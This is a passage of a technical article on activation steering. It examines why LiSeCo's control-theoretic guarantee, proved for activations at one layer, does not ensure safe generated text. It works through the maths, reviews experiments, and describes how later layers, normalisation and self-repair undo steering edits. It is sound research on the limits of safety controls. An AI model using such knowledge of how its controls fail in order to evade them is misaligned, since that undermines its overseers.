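# Why steering guarantees at one layer fail to carry over to a language model's outputs and later tokens

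## What is a steering guarantee, and what would it have to say about the text?

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. The trained weights and the prompt stay the same. Most steering is empirical. Researchers find an edit that seems to have the effect they want, try it on some prompts and report how often it worked. Since 2024, several methods have also come with theorems based on control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep furnaces and aircraft within limits. A steering guarantee is a theorem of this kind, stating that some quantity will lie within a given range after the edit. An early method with such a guarantee is LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), which Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) applied to toxicity, sentiment and switching a model from English to Spanish.

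LiSeCo's guarantee covers a property of activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds for one token position after a given layer. A theorem about activations at the layer where the edit happens is a layer-local guarantee. Someone who wants their customer-service chatbot not to insult people needs an output-level guarantee, which is a statement about the generated text or its probability. Getting from a layer-local guarantee to an output-level one takes further argument, and seeing how much requires knowing how the model turns a vector into a word.

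### From vector to word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 entries in Llama 3.1, a model family Meta released in 2024). Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for" as a running example in *Transformers*, a draft chapter of their textbook on language processing. This section follows the phrase's last token, "for".

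The model first looks up the token in a matrix E, which holds one row of d numbers for every vocabulary entry. The row for the token "for" is its embedding. The model adds information about the token's position here or, in some models, inside the layers. The original 2017 transformer used d = 512, and the largest Llama 3.1 model uses d = 16,384.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in a small model and 126 in the largest Llama 3.1. Each layer has two working parts, attention and a feedforward network, and each part reads the current vector and adds its own output to it:

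new x = x + attention output + feedforward output

The feedforward part reads x after the attention output has been added to it, and both parts normalise their inputs. The resulting running sum is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so a layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

The feedforward network works on one position at a time, so a position can get information from other tokens only through attention. The layer computes a key and a value from each position's vector, and a query from the current position's vector. The better an earlier key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value goes into the attention output. A position cannot draw on later ones, so "for" can use information from "thanks" but not the reverse.

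After the last layer the model multiplies the vector for "for" by an unembedding matrix, usually E turned on its side. This yields one score per vocabulary entry, the logit u. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Exponentials are always positive, so with finite logits no token has a probability of exactly zero. Editing an activation can therefore make an insult very improbable, but cannot by itself make it impossible. Sampling, the step that picks a token from the distribution, can sometimes make it impossible. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and draws at random among them. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A token that either top-k or top-p sampling discards has no chance of appearing at that step.

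The model then repeats the process with the new token added to its input. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give illustrative probabilities for this in the chapter *Large Language Models*. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. If the model samples "all", it runs again on the longer phrase and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. If it had sampled "the" first, the second pass would have started from a different phrase and, in general, produced a different distribution. Generation in which the model conditions on its own earlier output is called autoregressive.

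The model stores the keys and values of earlier positions, for every layer, in the KV cache (here, the attention cache), so on each pass it computes only the column for the newest token. This matters for steering because later tokens continue to use the stored keys and values. If a method edits the activation after layer 15, the keys and values that layers 16 and upwards compute from the edited vector stay in the cache for the rest of the text, while those from layers 1 to 15 at the same position are unaffected by the edit. If steering begins only with the first generated token, the prompt's unedited keys and values also stay available.

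### Two things that "time" can mean

Control theory describes a system by its state and a rule that produces the next state from the current one, x(t+1) = F(x(t)). For a furnace, t is clearly time, but for a language model it could be either the layer or the token position.

One option is depth. Cheng and Amo Alonso let t count layers, so the state is the activation and each layer updates it by one step. The number of steps is small and fixed. The update rule changes at each step because every layer has its own weights, and the process is deterministic once the earlier tokens are given.

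The other is sequence, where t counts tokens and the state is the text so far. The rule is the same at every step: run a complete forward pass, draw a token, usually at random, and append it to the text. The state therefore grows with each step, and the set-up does not fix when the run ends.

A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens computes 3,200 layer outputs for those tokens, one per layer for each token. The guarantee "the state stays in the region for all t" is therefore ambiguous. It covers the controlled layers during the production of a single token if t is the layer number, but the whole text if t is the token number. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), uses t first for the number of tokens so far, in a discussion of prompting, and a few paragraphs later for the layer number, in its account of LiSeCo.

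### The vocabulary of control

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute of a text, such as toxicity, from an activation. To build one, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations at some layer, and fit a weight vector w so that w·x, a weighted sum of the entries of activation x, predicts the label. A final function often maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The allowed region is the set of activations at that layer that the probe scores as acceptable. A probe can be wrong because it detects the attribute indirectly, just as a smoke alarm detects fire through particles in the air and can be set off by burnt toast.

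A steering vector is a fixed direction v that a method adds to the activation x, usually scaled by a strength λ, so that x becomes x + λv. A common way to compute v is to average the activations for texts in the desired style and subtract the average for texts in other styles.

The controller is the rule that decides the correction, like the software that sets the throttle in a car with cruise control. The setpoint is the value the controller is meant to reach and hold, like the temperature set on a thermostat. A disturbance is any influence on the state that the controller's model leaves out. An open window in winter is a disturbance for a heating system, and a prompt in a style the designers never tried may be one for a steering method.

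Open-loop control applies corrections that were fixed in advance. A simple toaster heats for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen. Closed-loop control, or feedback, bases the correction on a measurement of the current state, as when a person in the shower turns the tap until the water feels right. Adding the same λv to every activation is therefore open-loop. Nosrati and colleagues nevertheless classify it as "state-feedback", which seems to be a mistake, or at least a very generous use of the term. LiSeCo is closed-loop, because the probe's reading of the current activation determines whether the method intervenes and how far it moves the vector. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) interprets popular steering methods as proportional controllers, the simplest kind of feedback, in which the correction is proportional to the error. It then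 builds on them a fuller design with classical stability guarantees.

Feedback regulates only what the sensor measures, and this well-known limitation applies directly to steering. A thermostat next to a radiator can work perfectly, holding that corner of the house at 20 degrees, while the bedrooms stay cold.

### What has to hold between the activation and the text

Suppose a theorem proves that, after the edit at layer 15, the probe's toxicity score for the current token is at most 0.1. Any argument that the finished text will therefore not be toxic needs three links.

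1. The probe score must mean the attribute. A low score has to go with low toxicity, for the activations that actually occur under steering.
2. The edited layer must determine the next-token distribution. What the edit fixed at layer 15 has to constrain the probabilities that come out at the top.
3. One step must determine the whole text. Control over each next-token distribution has to add up to control over the sequence.

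None of these follows from the architecture. People, or a classifier used in their place, label a piece of writing as toxic, whereas the probe's score is computed from a vector. Fitting the probe makes the score agree with the labels on labelled examples, but whether they agree elsewhere has to be tested.

As for the step from layer to distribution, the residual stream makes the difficulty easy to write down. In a 32-layer model the final vector is

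x₃₂ = x₁₅ + (everything that layers 16 to 32 add)

and the theorem concerns only x₁₅. The remaining terms depend on x₁₅, but also on the keys and values in the cache. A bound on the first term gives a bound on the sum only if something is known about the rest.

The link from step to text runs through the chain rule of probability. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

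P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Toxicity is a property of the whole sequence. A threat can consist entirely of ordinary words, and an ugly word can appear in a sentence that condemns it, so checking for a simple list of bad tokens can't establish whether a text is toxic. Each sampled token also becomes part of the context for all later ones.

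A theorem about activations at one layer can be correct without covering the model's text. For example, suppose we choose a direction w at random and call an activation x "safe" whenever w·x ≤ 0. If an activation fails this test, we subtract its component along w, so that x becomes x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w. The product of w with the new vector is exactly zero, so the edited activation is always "safe", for every prompt and every model. But because w was chosen at random, the theorem doesn't establish safety in any ordinary sense. A method with a carefully trained probe is far better because experiments provide evidence that the probe tracks something real and that moving activations along it changes the text.

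An output-level guarantee would instead bound the probability of some property of the text. For example, for a given kind of prompt and a given sampling rule, the probability that a text of up to n tokens scores above α on a named toxicity scale would be at most ε. Nosrati and colleagues report a definition of roughly this type from work on prompting. A model is k–ε controllable on a dataset of starting texts and desired outputs if prompts of at most k tokens can produce all but a fraction ε of those outputs. This definition applies to text, but it covers what a prompt can elicit, not what steering can prevent. The survey's accompanying theorem is narrower. It gives a condition under which a single self-attention layer cannot reach a desired output, where "output" means a set of vectors. For whole models, the evidence comes from searching for prompts that work.

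The survey by Nosrati and colleagues also shows how easily readers can lose track of what a guarantee covers. Its table comparing model editing, activation steering, prompting and LiSeCo lists "provable guarantees" as LiSeCo's first strength. The table gives LiSeCo's objective as steering into "safe semantic regions", and lists among its limitations the need for offline training and the restriction to attributes defined in advance. It does not address whether the text follows the activations. Readers have to go back to the definition of a safe region to learn that it is the set of activations that a linear probe scores between two bounds. In a later list of open challenges, Nosrati and colleagues write that closed-loop activation controllers such as LiSeCo leave "long-horizon safety unresolved". This is compatible with the guarantee, because the theorem is about activations and long-horizon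 safety is about tokens, but the table alone does not make that clear.

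## What does moving an activation into an allowed region guarantee?

LiSeCo is the clearest case of a guarantee that applies only at one layer. Its theorem is short enough to derive in full, and its authors state a condition under which the guarantee would extend to the generated text. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) introduced the method in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, which Cheng and Amo Alonso have since rewritten.

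### The original problem and the relaxed one

LiSeCo uses one linear probe per layer. The probe at layer t has a weight vector wₜ and gives the activation xₜ the score ν(wₜ·xₜ), where wₜ·xₜ is the probe's logit and ν is a strictly increasing function. Normally ν is the logistic function ν(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The user sets the allowed region by choosing a range for the score, from αmin to αmax, for example 0 to 0.1 for toxicity.

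LiSeCo adds an edit θₜ to each activation. The original problem, number 7 in the current version, asks for the smallest edits over all T layers together:

minimise ‖θ₁‖² + … + ‖θ_T‖²

subject to αmin ≤ ν(wₜ·(xₜ + θₜ)) ≤ αmax at every layer t,

and xₜ₊₁ = layer(xₜ + θₜ), starting from the embedded prompt.

The size of the edits stands in for text quality, on the assumption that a model whose activations have barely moved will still write well. The last line holds the layer dynamics: what an edit does to one activation affects all the activations above it. This line makes the problem hard. The layers are so far from linear that no formula gives the best solution, and working backwards from the last layer would mean computing gradients through the model while it writes. LiSeCo therefore drops the dynamics and solves a separate problem, number 8, at each layer:

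minimise ‖θₜ‖² subject to αmin ≤ ν(wₜ·(xₜ + θₜ)) ≤ αmax.

Even with this relaxation, the edited activations meet every constraint of problem 7, because the model still runs the dynamics itself and LiSeCo computes each edit from the current activation, which already includes the effects of all earlier edits. However, the edits may be larger in total than necessary.

Correcting activations one layer at a time can change them more than planning the corrections together. Suppose a model has two layers with one-number activations, the allowed region at both layers is "at most 1", the second layer triples its input, and the first activation is exactly 1. If we correct each layer in turn, we leave the first activation alone, get 3 at the second layer and subtract 2, so the sum of squared changes is 2² = 4. If we plan ahead, we subtract 0.6 at the first layer, get 1.2 at the second and subtract 0.2,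 so the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. Both solutions end inside the region at both layers, but the first disturbs the model ten times as much by this measure.

An exact solution of problem 7 would thus have given gentler edits, but it still would not have guaranteed anything about the text, because the problem constrains only probe scores at each layer during a single forward pass.

### The smallest edit

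Problem 8 has a closed-form solution. Suppose the score is too high. Since ν is strictly increasing, "the score is at most αmax" means the same as "the logit is at most ν⁻¹(αmax)", where ν⁻¹ is the inverse of ν. For the logistic function, ν⁻¹(α) = log(α/(1 − α)). An edit θ changes the logit by w·θ, so the change we need is

c = ν⁻¹(αmax) − w·x,

which is negative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·θ| is never greater than ‖w‖‖θ‖, and the two are equal only when θ is parallel to w. No edit shorter than |c|/‖w‖ can therefore do the job, and the only one of exactly that length is

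θ* = [(ν⁻¹(αmax) − w·x) / ‖w‖²] w.

If the score is too high, substituting θ* gives w·(x + θ*) = ν⁻¹(αmax), so the edited activation lands on the boundary of the allowed region, at the point closest to where it started. If the score is too low, αmin replaces αmax. If the score is already in range, θ* is zero.

Take a probe whose weight vector has length 2 and an activation with logit 2. Its score is ν(2), or about 0.88. With an upper limit of 0.1, the target logit is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.197. The logit has to fall by 4.197, and the edit has length 4.197/2 = 2.10. Stricter limits need longer edits:

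| Upper limit on the score | Logit after the edit | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.197 | 2.10 |
| 0.01 | −4.595 | 3.30 |
| 10⁻⁸ | −18.42 | 10.21 |

The table in the main text of the current version has the correct formula for implementing the method. The appendix restates the theorem with ν(α) instead of ν⁻¹(α), although the proof has the correct inverse one line earlier. In the example, the misprinted formula would move the logit only to ν(0.1) = 0.525, which leaves the score at 0.63.

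### What the proof depends on

The derivation needs ν to be strictly increasing and w to be non-zero. It does not depend on w being trained on toxic comments or on x coming from a language model. The randomly chosen "safe" direction described earlier is therefore a special case of LiSeCo's theorem, with an upper limit of 0.5 and no lower limit.

*DeepFool* (2015) uses the same step to make image classifiers mislabel pictures. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that flips the decision is the orthogonal projection onto the boundary, and the method repeats this step on successive linear approximations of a neural network. The aim is to change the classifier's label while the picture still looks the same to a person. LiSeCo, by contrast, is only useful if the meaning changes along with the probe's output. The geometry is identical in both cases, so experiments are needed to tell whether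 an edit has changed the meaning or only the probe's output.

The 2024 version describes its guarantee as holding "in probability", but the theorem contains no randomness. After the edit, the score is certain to be at most α. However, a score of 0.1 may not mean a 10% chance of toxic text. Even if a probe's scores match the true frequencies on ordinary activations, they may not match them on edited ones, which all sit exactly on the boundary.

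In practice, α behaves more like a strength setting. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, used LiSeCo to make models continue a story in a different language. They tried values of α from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ was the best single value across their models. If α were the probability of getting the wrong language, 0.01 would be low enough for most purposes and 10⁻⁸ would be far stricter than necessary. In the worked example, lowering α from 0.1 to 10⁻⁸ makes the edit nearly five times as long, and the larger edit is presumably what helped. Since 10⁻⁸ was also the smallest value they tried, the best value may be smaller still.

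### How the edit compares with other methods

Proposition F.1 in the current version of the LiSeCo paper rewrites the edit as a matrix times the activation plus a constant vector, θ = Mx + b. Whenever the score is outside the range,

M = −wwᵀ/‖w‖² and b = ν⁻¹(α) w/‖w‖²,

with α the limit that the score has crossed. (The proposition as printed leaves the norm in b unsquared, and its proof has the correct square.) The first term removes everything the activation contains along w. The second puts back the amount that produces the requested score. Inside the range both are zero.

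Cheng and Amo Alonso point out that activation transport (AcT), which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues developed in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), has this form. AcT treats each coordinate of the activation separately. It collects the coordinate's values for, say, toxic and non-toxic sentences, sorts both lists, and fits a straight line that maps the first list onto the second. A value a then becomes ωa + β. Since θ is the amount added, it equals (ω − 1)a + β for that coordinate. The matrix M for AcT therefore has the values ω − 1 on its diagonal, not ω as the LiSeCo paper states.

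With that corrected, both methods make affine edits, but neither is a special case of the other. AcT can rescale every coordinate but never mixes them, while LiSeCo mixes all the coordinates that w involves and changes the activation along only one direction. LiSeCo also leaves an activation unchanged if its probe already accepts it, a check AcT can't make because it has no probe. AcT pairs values by their rank in the two sorted lists, so the source and target texts need not correspond. The LiSeCo paper's claim that AcT needs aligned pairs of texts therefore looks wrong.

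Rodríguez and colleagues show that eight earlier interventions also have the affine form, most of which simply add a constant vector. LiSeCo's guarantee comes from choosing the length of the step separately for each activation so that the probe's reading hits a target, not from the affine form itself. An appendix to the LiSeCo paper reverses the problem by fixing the length of the edit and lowering the toxicity score as far as that length allows. The solution is ordinary steering with a fixed vector, which moves every activation the same distance against w and no longer guarantees any particular score.

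The same kind of theorem holds for other methods with an exact target. Cheng and Amo Alonso also prove one for LoReFT, which learns its edits from examples. LoReFT computes several weighted sums of the activation and makes the smallest edit that moves them to learned target values. The sums are guaranteed to reach their targets, as LiSeCo's logit is. Few people would call this a safety guarantee, since the targets are learned by lowering a loss on examples.

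AcT accounts more carefully for the effect of earlier edits on later layers. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the map for the first layer, run the model with that map in place, fit the map for the second layer on the resulting activations, and so on. They found this more effective than fitting all the maps at once. LiSeCo trains all its probes on activations from the unedited model, although in use the probe at layer 20 receives activations that edits at lower layers have already altered. The theorem holds either way, because it doesn't depend on the probes' training data.

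### From the activation to the output

The guarantee in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* has been worded more modestly over time. According to the 2024 abstract, the intervention is guaranteed "to steer the output into the allowed region". This cannot be literally true, because the allowed region is a set of activations and the output is text. In the version for a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, the abstract instead says that trajectories of activations are guaranteed to stay away from regions "corresponding to undesired meanings". This correctly applies the guarantee to activations, but it still relies on those regions matching the undesired meanings. In the current version, Cheng and Amo Alonso explicitly distinguish controlling activations, which the theorem covers, from steering outputs, which they treat as a hypothesis to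 test.

"Performative guarantees" in the old title presumably meant guarantees of performance, but the philosophical sense of "performative" also fits. Philosophers call an utterance performative when saying it makes it true, as with a promise. LiSeCo's guarantee is similar because the edit itself makes the guarantee true.

What would it take to get from controlled activations to controlled text? Lemma C.1 in the current version gives a sufficient condition. Let a be the attribute scorer, the function that gives an output its toxicity score, and let l stand for the layers. The condition is that the probe f at layer t satisfies

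f(x) = a(l_T(… lₜ₊₁(x) …)) for every x in the whole activation space.

If the probe's value f(x) always equals the attribute of the output, then keeping f(x) within a set of acceptable values keeps the attribute within the same set. This lemma is correct, because a bound on one of two equal functions is also a bound on the other. But it assumes what had to be proved, which is that the probe at layer 15 agrees with the output's score after 17 more layers, even when steering has changed the activation.

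The condition is also very unlikely to hold, even roughly. A linear probe's score does not change when x moves at right angles to w, so for the condition to hold, moving the activation in any of those d − 1 directions would have to leave the output's toxicity unchanged. The layers above also use the attention cache, so the same x can lead to different outputs after different prompts, even though f gives it only one score.

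Comparing layers also tests the condition. If the probes at layers 5 and 15 both satisfied it, each would equal the score of the same output, so they would always agree. But in the 2024 version, the accuracy of the toxicity probes rises through the network, from somewhat above 65% at the weakest layers to about 90% in the middle ones. Probes with different accuracies on the same comments must disagree about some of them, so the condition fails for at least some layers on ordinary text. This may be partly because the probes learn a different task. Cheng and colleagues trained them to recognise whether the text up to the current token is toxic, while the lemma requires them to predict what the model will write next. The two can differ, for example when a toxic quotation has a civil continuation.

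The equation also has a more basic defect, because the scorer takes a string but the layers return only what the model needs to pick the next token, so the scorer can't be applied to their output. We could fix this by defining a as the average score of all the texts the model might go on to write from x. The new condition makes sense but is even harder for the probe to meet. A single weighted sum, read at one token, would have to predict the average over all continuations, under the sampling rule in use and with all later steering included. Nosrati and colleagues note in their survey that activation engineering still lacks a formal theory of reachability, meaning an account of which outputs its edits can produce.

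### What the experiments found

No theorem links an activation's region to the generated text, so the evidence for an effect on text comes from experiments. In the 2024 version, Cheng and colleagues trained toxicity probes on about 30,000 online comments, half of which human annotators had labelled toxic. They then drew 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Half of the 300 had a toxic continuation in the original data. Each model generated up to 50 tokens per prompt with greedy decoding, and a separate classifier trained on tweets scored the results. For each model, they then built a test set from the prompts that the unsteered model had continued toxically and an equal number that it had not. The first group had 25 prompts for Llama-3-8B and 37 each for Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

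These numbers are small. Also, if we select prompts because the unsteered model wrote something toxic, almost any disturbance of the model will lower the average toxicity, because it can hardly go up. An edit along a random direction would have shown how much of the drop came from disturbance alone, but the 2024 version compared steering only with the unsteered model, instruction-tuned models and a fixed steering vector.

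The share of toxic texts fell as the limit became stricter, but the limit acted as an upper bound on that share only for Mistral. Cheng and colleagues wrote that it "theoretically should" act as one. This doesn't follow from the theorem, though it would if the probes' scores reliably predicted the toxicity of the text. They tested this too, and the rank correlation between the probes' scores and the separate classifier's was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. The limit worked as hoped only for Mistral, which also had the best-aligned probe. This is consistent with the method being limited by the quality of the probe.

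The current version replaces Pythia with Gemma-2-2B, allows a lower limit as well as an upper one, adds the sentiment and language tasks, and uses a separate classifier for each attribute. It also includes prompts unlike the training texts. On ordinary prompts, the probe scores fell within every requested range. This confirms that the code works, and the theorem appears to rule out any other result.

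In the generated text, the measured attribute rose in all three tasks as Cheng and Amo Alonso raised the setting α, but it didn't match the setting. For example, asking for a score of 0.3 does not give text that the outside classifier rates at 0.3. Only language steering covered the full range, from almost entirely one language to almost entirely the other. The steady rise is good evidence that the probe directions have some influence on what the model writes. One can therefore use α to adjust the attribute, provided one first measures the effect of each value for the model and task at hand.

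An experiment on which layers to edit shows that the theorem and the outcome are only loosely connected. The table gives the average probability a language classifier assigned to Spanish when Cheng and Amo Alonso steered from English to Spanish at different layers.

| Layers edited | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Middle only | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
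| Last only | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Layers below 8 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Layers 8 and up | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| All | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The theorem holds at the edited layers in every row, but the outcomes range from 0.40 to 0.99. Without a row for the unsteered models, we can't tell how much the single-layer edits achieved, but they clearly fell far short of controlling the outcome reliably.

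The row for the last layer is the most surprising. The three models score between 0.40 and 0.45 there, even though no later layer could restore the English and only the step that turns the final vector into token probabilities remains. Two possible explanations are consistent with the theorem. The probe may have found a direction that distinguishes English from Spanish activations but has little to do with how the model chooses between English and Spanish words, or the edit may have been too small.

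Editing every layer makes the text less fluent. For Mistral, it gave a perplexity of 41.8, against 11.8 when the edits began at layer 8. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore recommend editing only about the last two-thirds of the layers. The 2024 version edited all of them. In one example, Mistral was given an opening about publishing unbelievable stories every Monday and a toxicity limit of 0.01. It produced a few broken words and then a long row of quotation marks, even though all of its edited activations were in the allowed region. In the current version, the same prompt, model and limit yield a readable passage about climbing.

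In the broadest test so far, Michaelov and colleagues compared LiSeCo with a fixed steering vector on eight models and twelve language pairs, with 1,512 story openings per pair. A continuation counted as a success only if it was in the right language, well formed, and closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one. LiSeCo did better for five models and worse for EuroLLM and Gemma 3, with no clear difference for Qwen 3. All eight models could be steered into English, but EuroLLM and Gemma 3 were hard to steer out of it. For EuroLLM, LiSeCo worked only when steering into English or from English to Spanish.

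Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the probes are at fault. Each probe separates only two languages, but the models handle many, so the region on the "Hindi" side of an English–Hindi boundary may also contain activations for French or Chinese. They also note that a probe can accurately distinguish two languages even if its boundary has no causal effect on which language the model writes. The theorem helps narrow down the cause when a model continues in English, because it guarantees that the edit moved the activation into the region. The problem must then be either where the probe placed the boundary or what happened to the activation afterwards.

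## How can later layers undo a constraint enforced at an earlier one?

When LiSeCo moves an activation into the allowed region after layer 15 of a 32-layer model, 17 more layers run before the model outputs a token. LiSeCo's theorem does not limit what those layers add to the residual stream.

### The residual stream after an edit

Let θ be the edit after layer 15, and let G′ be the sum of everything that layers 16 to 32 add once the edit is in place. The final vector is then

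x₃₂ = x₁₅ + θ + G′.

Without the edit, the same layers would have added some other sum G, and the final vector would have been x₁₅ + G. The edit therefore changes the final vector by

θ + R, where R = G′ − G.

An attribute that the edit removed can reappear at the top layer because G already contained it, so the later layers would have added it even without the edit. It can also reappear because R points against θ, meaning the later layers produced different outputs from the edited activation and those differences cancel the edit.

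Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the output of a steered model in the same form and prove a limit on the later layers' contribution, G′. Every layer normalises its input, rescaling the vector to a standard size before using it, so G′ stays bounded however large θ becomes. A large enough edit can therefore always outweigh the later layers' contribution, but the model then stops responding to the prompt. This happens because the final vector is also normalised before unembedding in these models, so as the edit grows, the logits approach those that the steering vector would produce alone. With a vector for "joy" at a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

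At ordinary steering strengths, later layers can still change the result considerably. After an edit removes the toxicity direction from an activation, the activation may still encode the topic, the tone of the conversation and who is speaking. A later feedforward network can compute toxicity from these and write it back into the residual stream. Attention can also copy it from other positions, such as those of an unedited prompt that contains an insult.

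Normalisation can weaken an edit without any layer reacting to its content. An edit of length 5 makes up a tenth of a vector of length 50, but only a fortieth once later layers have brought the length to 200. If an edit removes something and so shortens the vector, normalisation also scales up whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this. Let S be the scale of the final vector before the removal and S′ the scale after it. The change in a token's logit is

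(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct change,

where the direct change is what the removed part had itself contributed, with a minus sign. Suppose the token's logit was 15, the removed part contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling the vector by 2% has made up for more than half of the loss.

Later layers can also amplify an edit, and steering would be of little use if they never did. If a layer responds to a small amount of a feature by adding more of it, R points in the same direction as θ, and the final change is larger than the edit.

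### Two examples in two dimensions

An example with two-coordinate activations shows how a constraint can fail whether or not later layers react to the edit. Suppose the first coordinate is the probe's reading, and the allowed region contains all activations where it is at most 0. If the activation is (2, 3), the smallest edit that moves it into the allowed region subtracts 2 from the first coordinate, giving (0, 3).

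Suppose the next layer adds 0.8 times the second coordinate to the first. The result is (2.4, 3), which is further outside the allowed region than the activation was before the edit. The edit still lowers the first coordinate by exactly 2, since the result without it would have been (4.4, 3). The layer has therefore not undone any of the edit, and R is zero. The constraint fails because the layer adds 2.4 to the first coordinate with or without the edit.

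Now suppose the next layer predicts the first coordinate as two-thirds of the second, which is 2 here, and moves the first coordinate 90% of the way towards that prediction. The unedited activation, (2, 3), already matches the prediction and doesn't change, but the edited one moves from (0, 3) to (1.8, 3). The original change of 2 has shrunk to 0.2, so the layer has undone 90% of the edit. Another layer of the same kind would leave 0.02.

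Anyone who knew these layers could compensate by moving the activation past the boundary. For the first coordinate to end at 0 after the layer that adds 0.8 times the second coordinate, the edit has to move it to −2.4, a distance of 4.4. For the layer that moves it 90% of the way back, the edit has to move it to −18, a distance of 20. Controllers that use a linearised model of the later layers attempt this kind of calculation. LiSeCo's formula contains only the current activation and the probe, so it gives an edit of length 2 in both cases.

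### Enforcing the constraint at every layer

One remedy is to enforce the constraint again after each layer, as LiSeCo does when it edits every layer. In the examples, this subtracts the new 2.4 or 1.8 and returns the activation to (0, 3), so the probe's output is 0 after every layer, as the theorem guarantees.

However, the second coordinate is still 3, and the attribute can be recovered from it by any component that reads it. If the unembedding matrix scores an insult as the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second, the insult gets a score of 2.4 even though the constraint holds at every layer, including the last.

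The attribute can also get past the constraint within a single layer, because LiSeCo edits the residual stream only after the feedforward network has added its output. The feedforward network can use whatever attention brings in from the prompt, and its output can carry the attribute in directions that the probe doesn't measure. Fitting more probes to what remains and constraining those directions as well may take many probes, because the stream has thousands of dimensions. A linear probe can also miss an attribute that a later layer computes from, say, the product of two coordinates.

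In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers among the examples. They also ran each prompt with the answers correctly matched, and copied the final token's activation from that run into the shuffled one. Copying it after only one layer (block 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, block 8 in Llama-3.1-8B) gave less than 2% of the improvement they got from copying it at that layer and every later one.

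The repeated replacement led to the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. This success is partly built into the procedure, which also overwrites the last layer's vector, from which the model picks the first token of its answer. The result doesn't carry over to LiSeCo, which fixes only one number per layer and leaves the rest of the vector free. The failure of the single replacement is more informative, because even the activation that the model itself produces for the correct prompt had almost no effect when the rest of the run stayed the same. One likely reason is that the later layers were still attending to the shuffled examples at the other positions. The final token may also not yet hold much information about the task at such an early layer.

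### Self-repair

Interpretability researchers encountered the same problem before anyone proved theorems about steering. To find out what a component does, they ablate it, replacing its output with zeros, an average, or its output on some other prompt. An ablation is also an edit, with θ equal to the replacement minus the original output. If the model's answer hardly changes, the component may still be important, because other components may have compensated for its loss.

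In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the top token, with the total effect of ablating the layer while everything downstream was free to change.

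The two measures often disagreed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late feedforward layers that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less after an ablation. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers had earlier found similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suggested that it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, since their model had trained without dropout.

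Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

When many of the heads in later layers were ablated, the rest of the model made up for part of the lost contribution on average, an effect called self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Normalisation alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though this figure is only a rough indication. Small sets of neurons accounted for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer,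 the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. These neurons had often counteracted the head before the ablation and did so less afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that models have this ability, even though nobody ablates their parts in normal use, because each layer reduces whatever error remains in the stream's current estimate of the answer. If an early head leaves an error, a later head can reduce it. In support, they fed some heads' outputs back into those heads' own inputs and found that certain heads then contributed less. They also give evidence against the idea, such as heads that seem to have no substitute. If the idea is right, layers that correct errors in the estimate would also tend to correct a steering edit.

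### Telling compensation from failure to propagate

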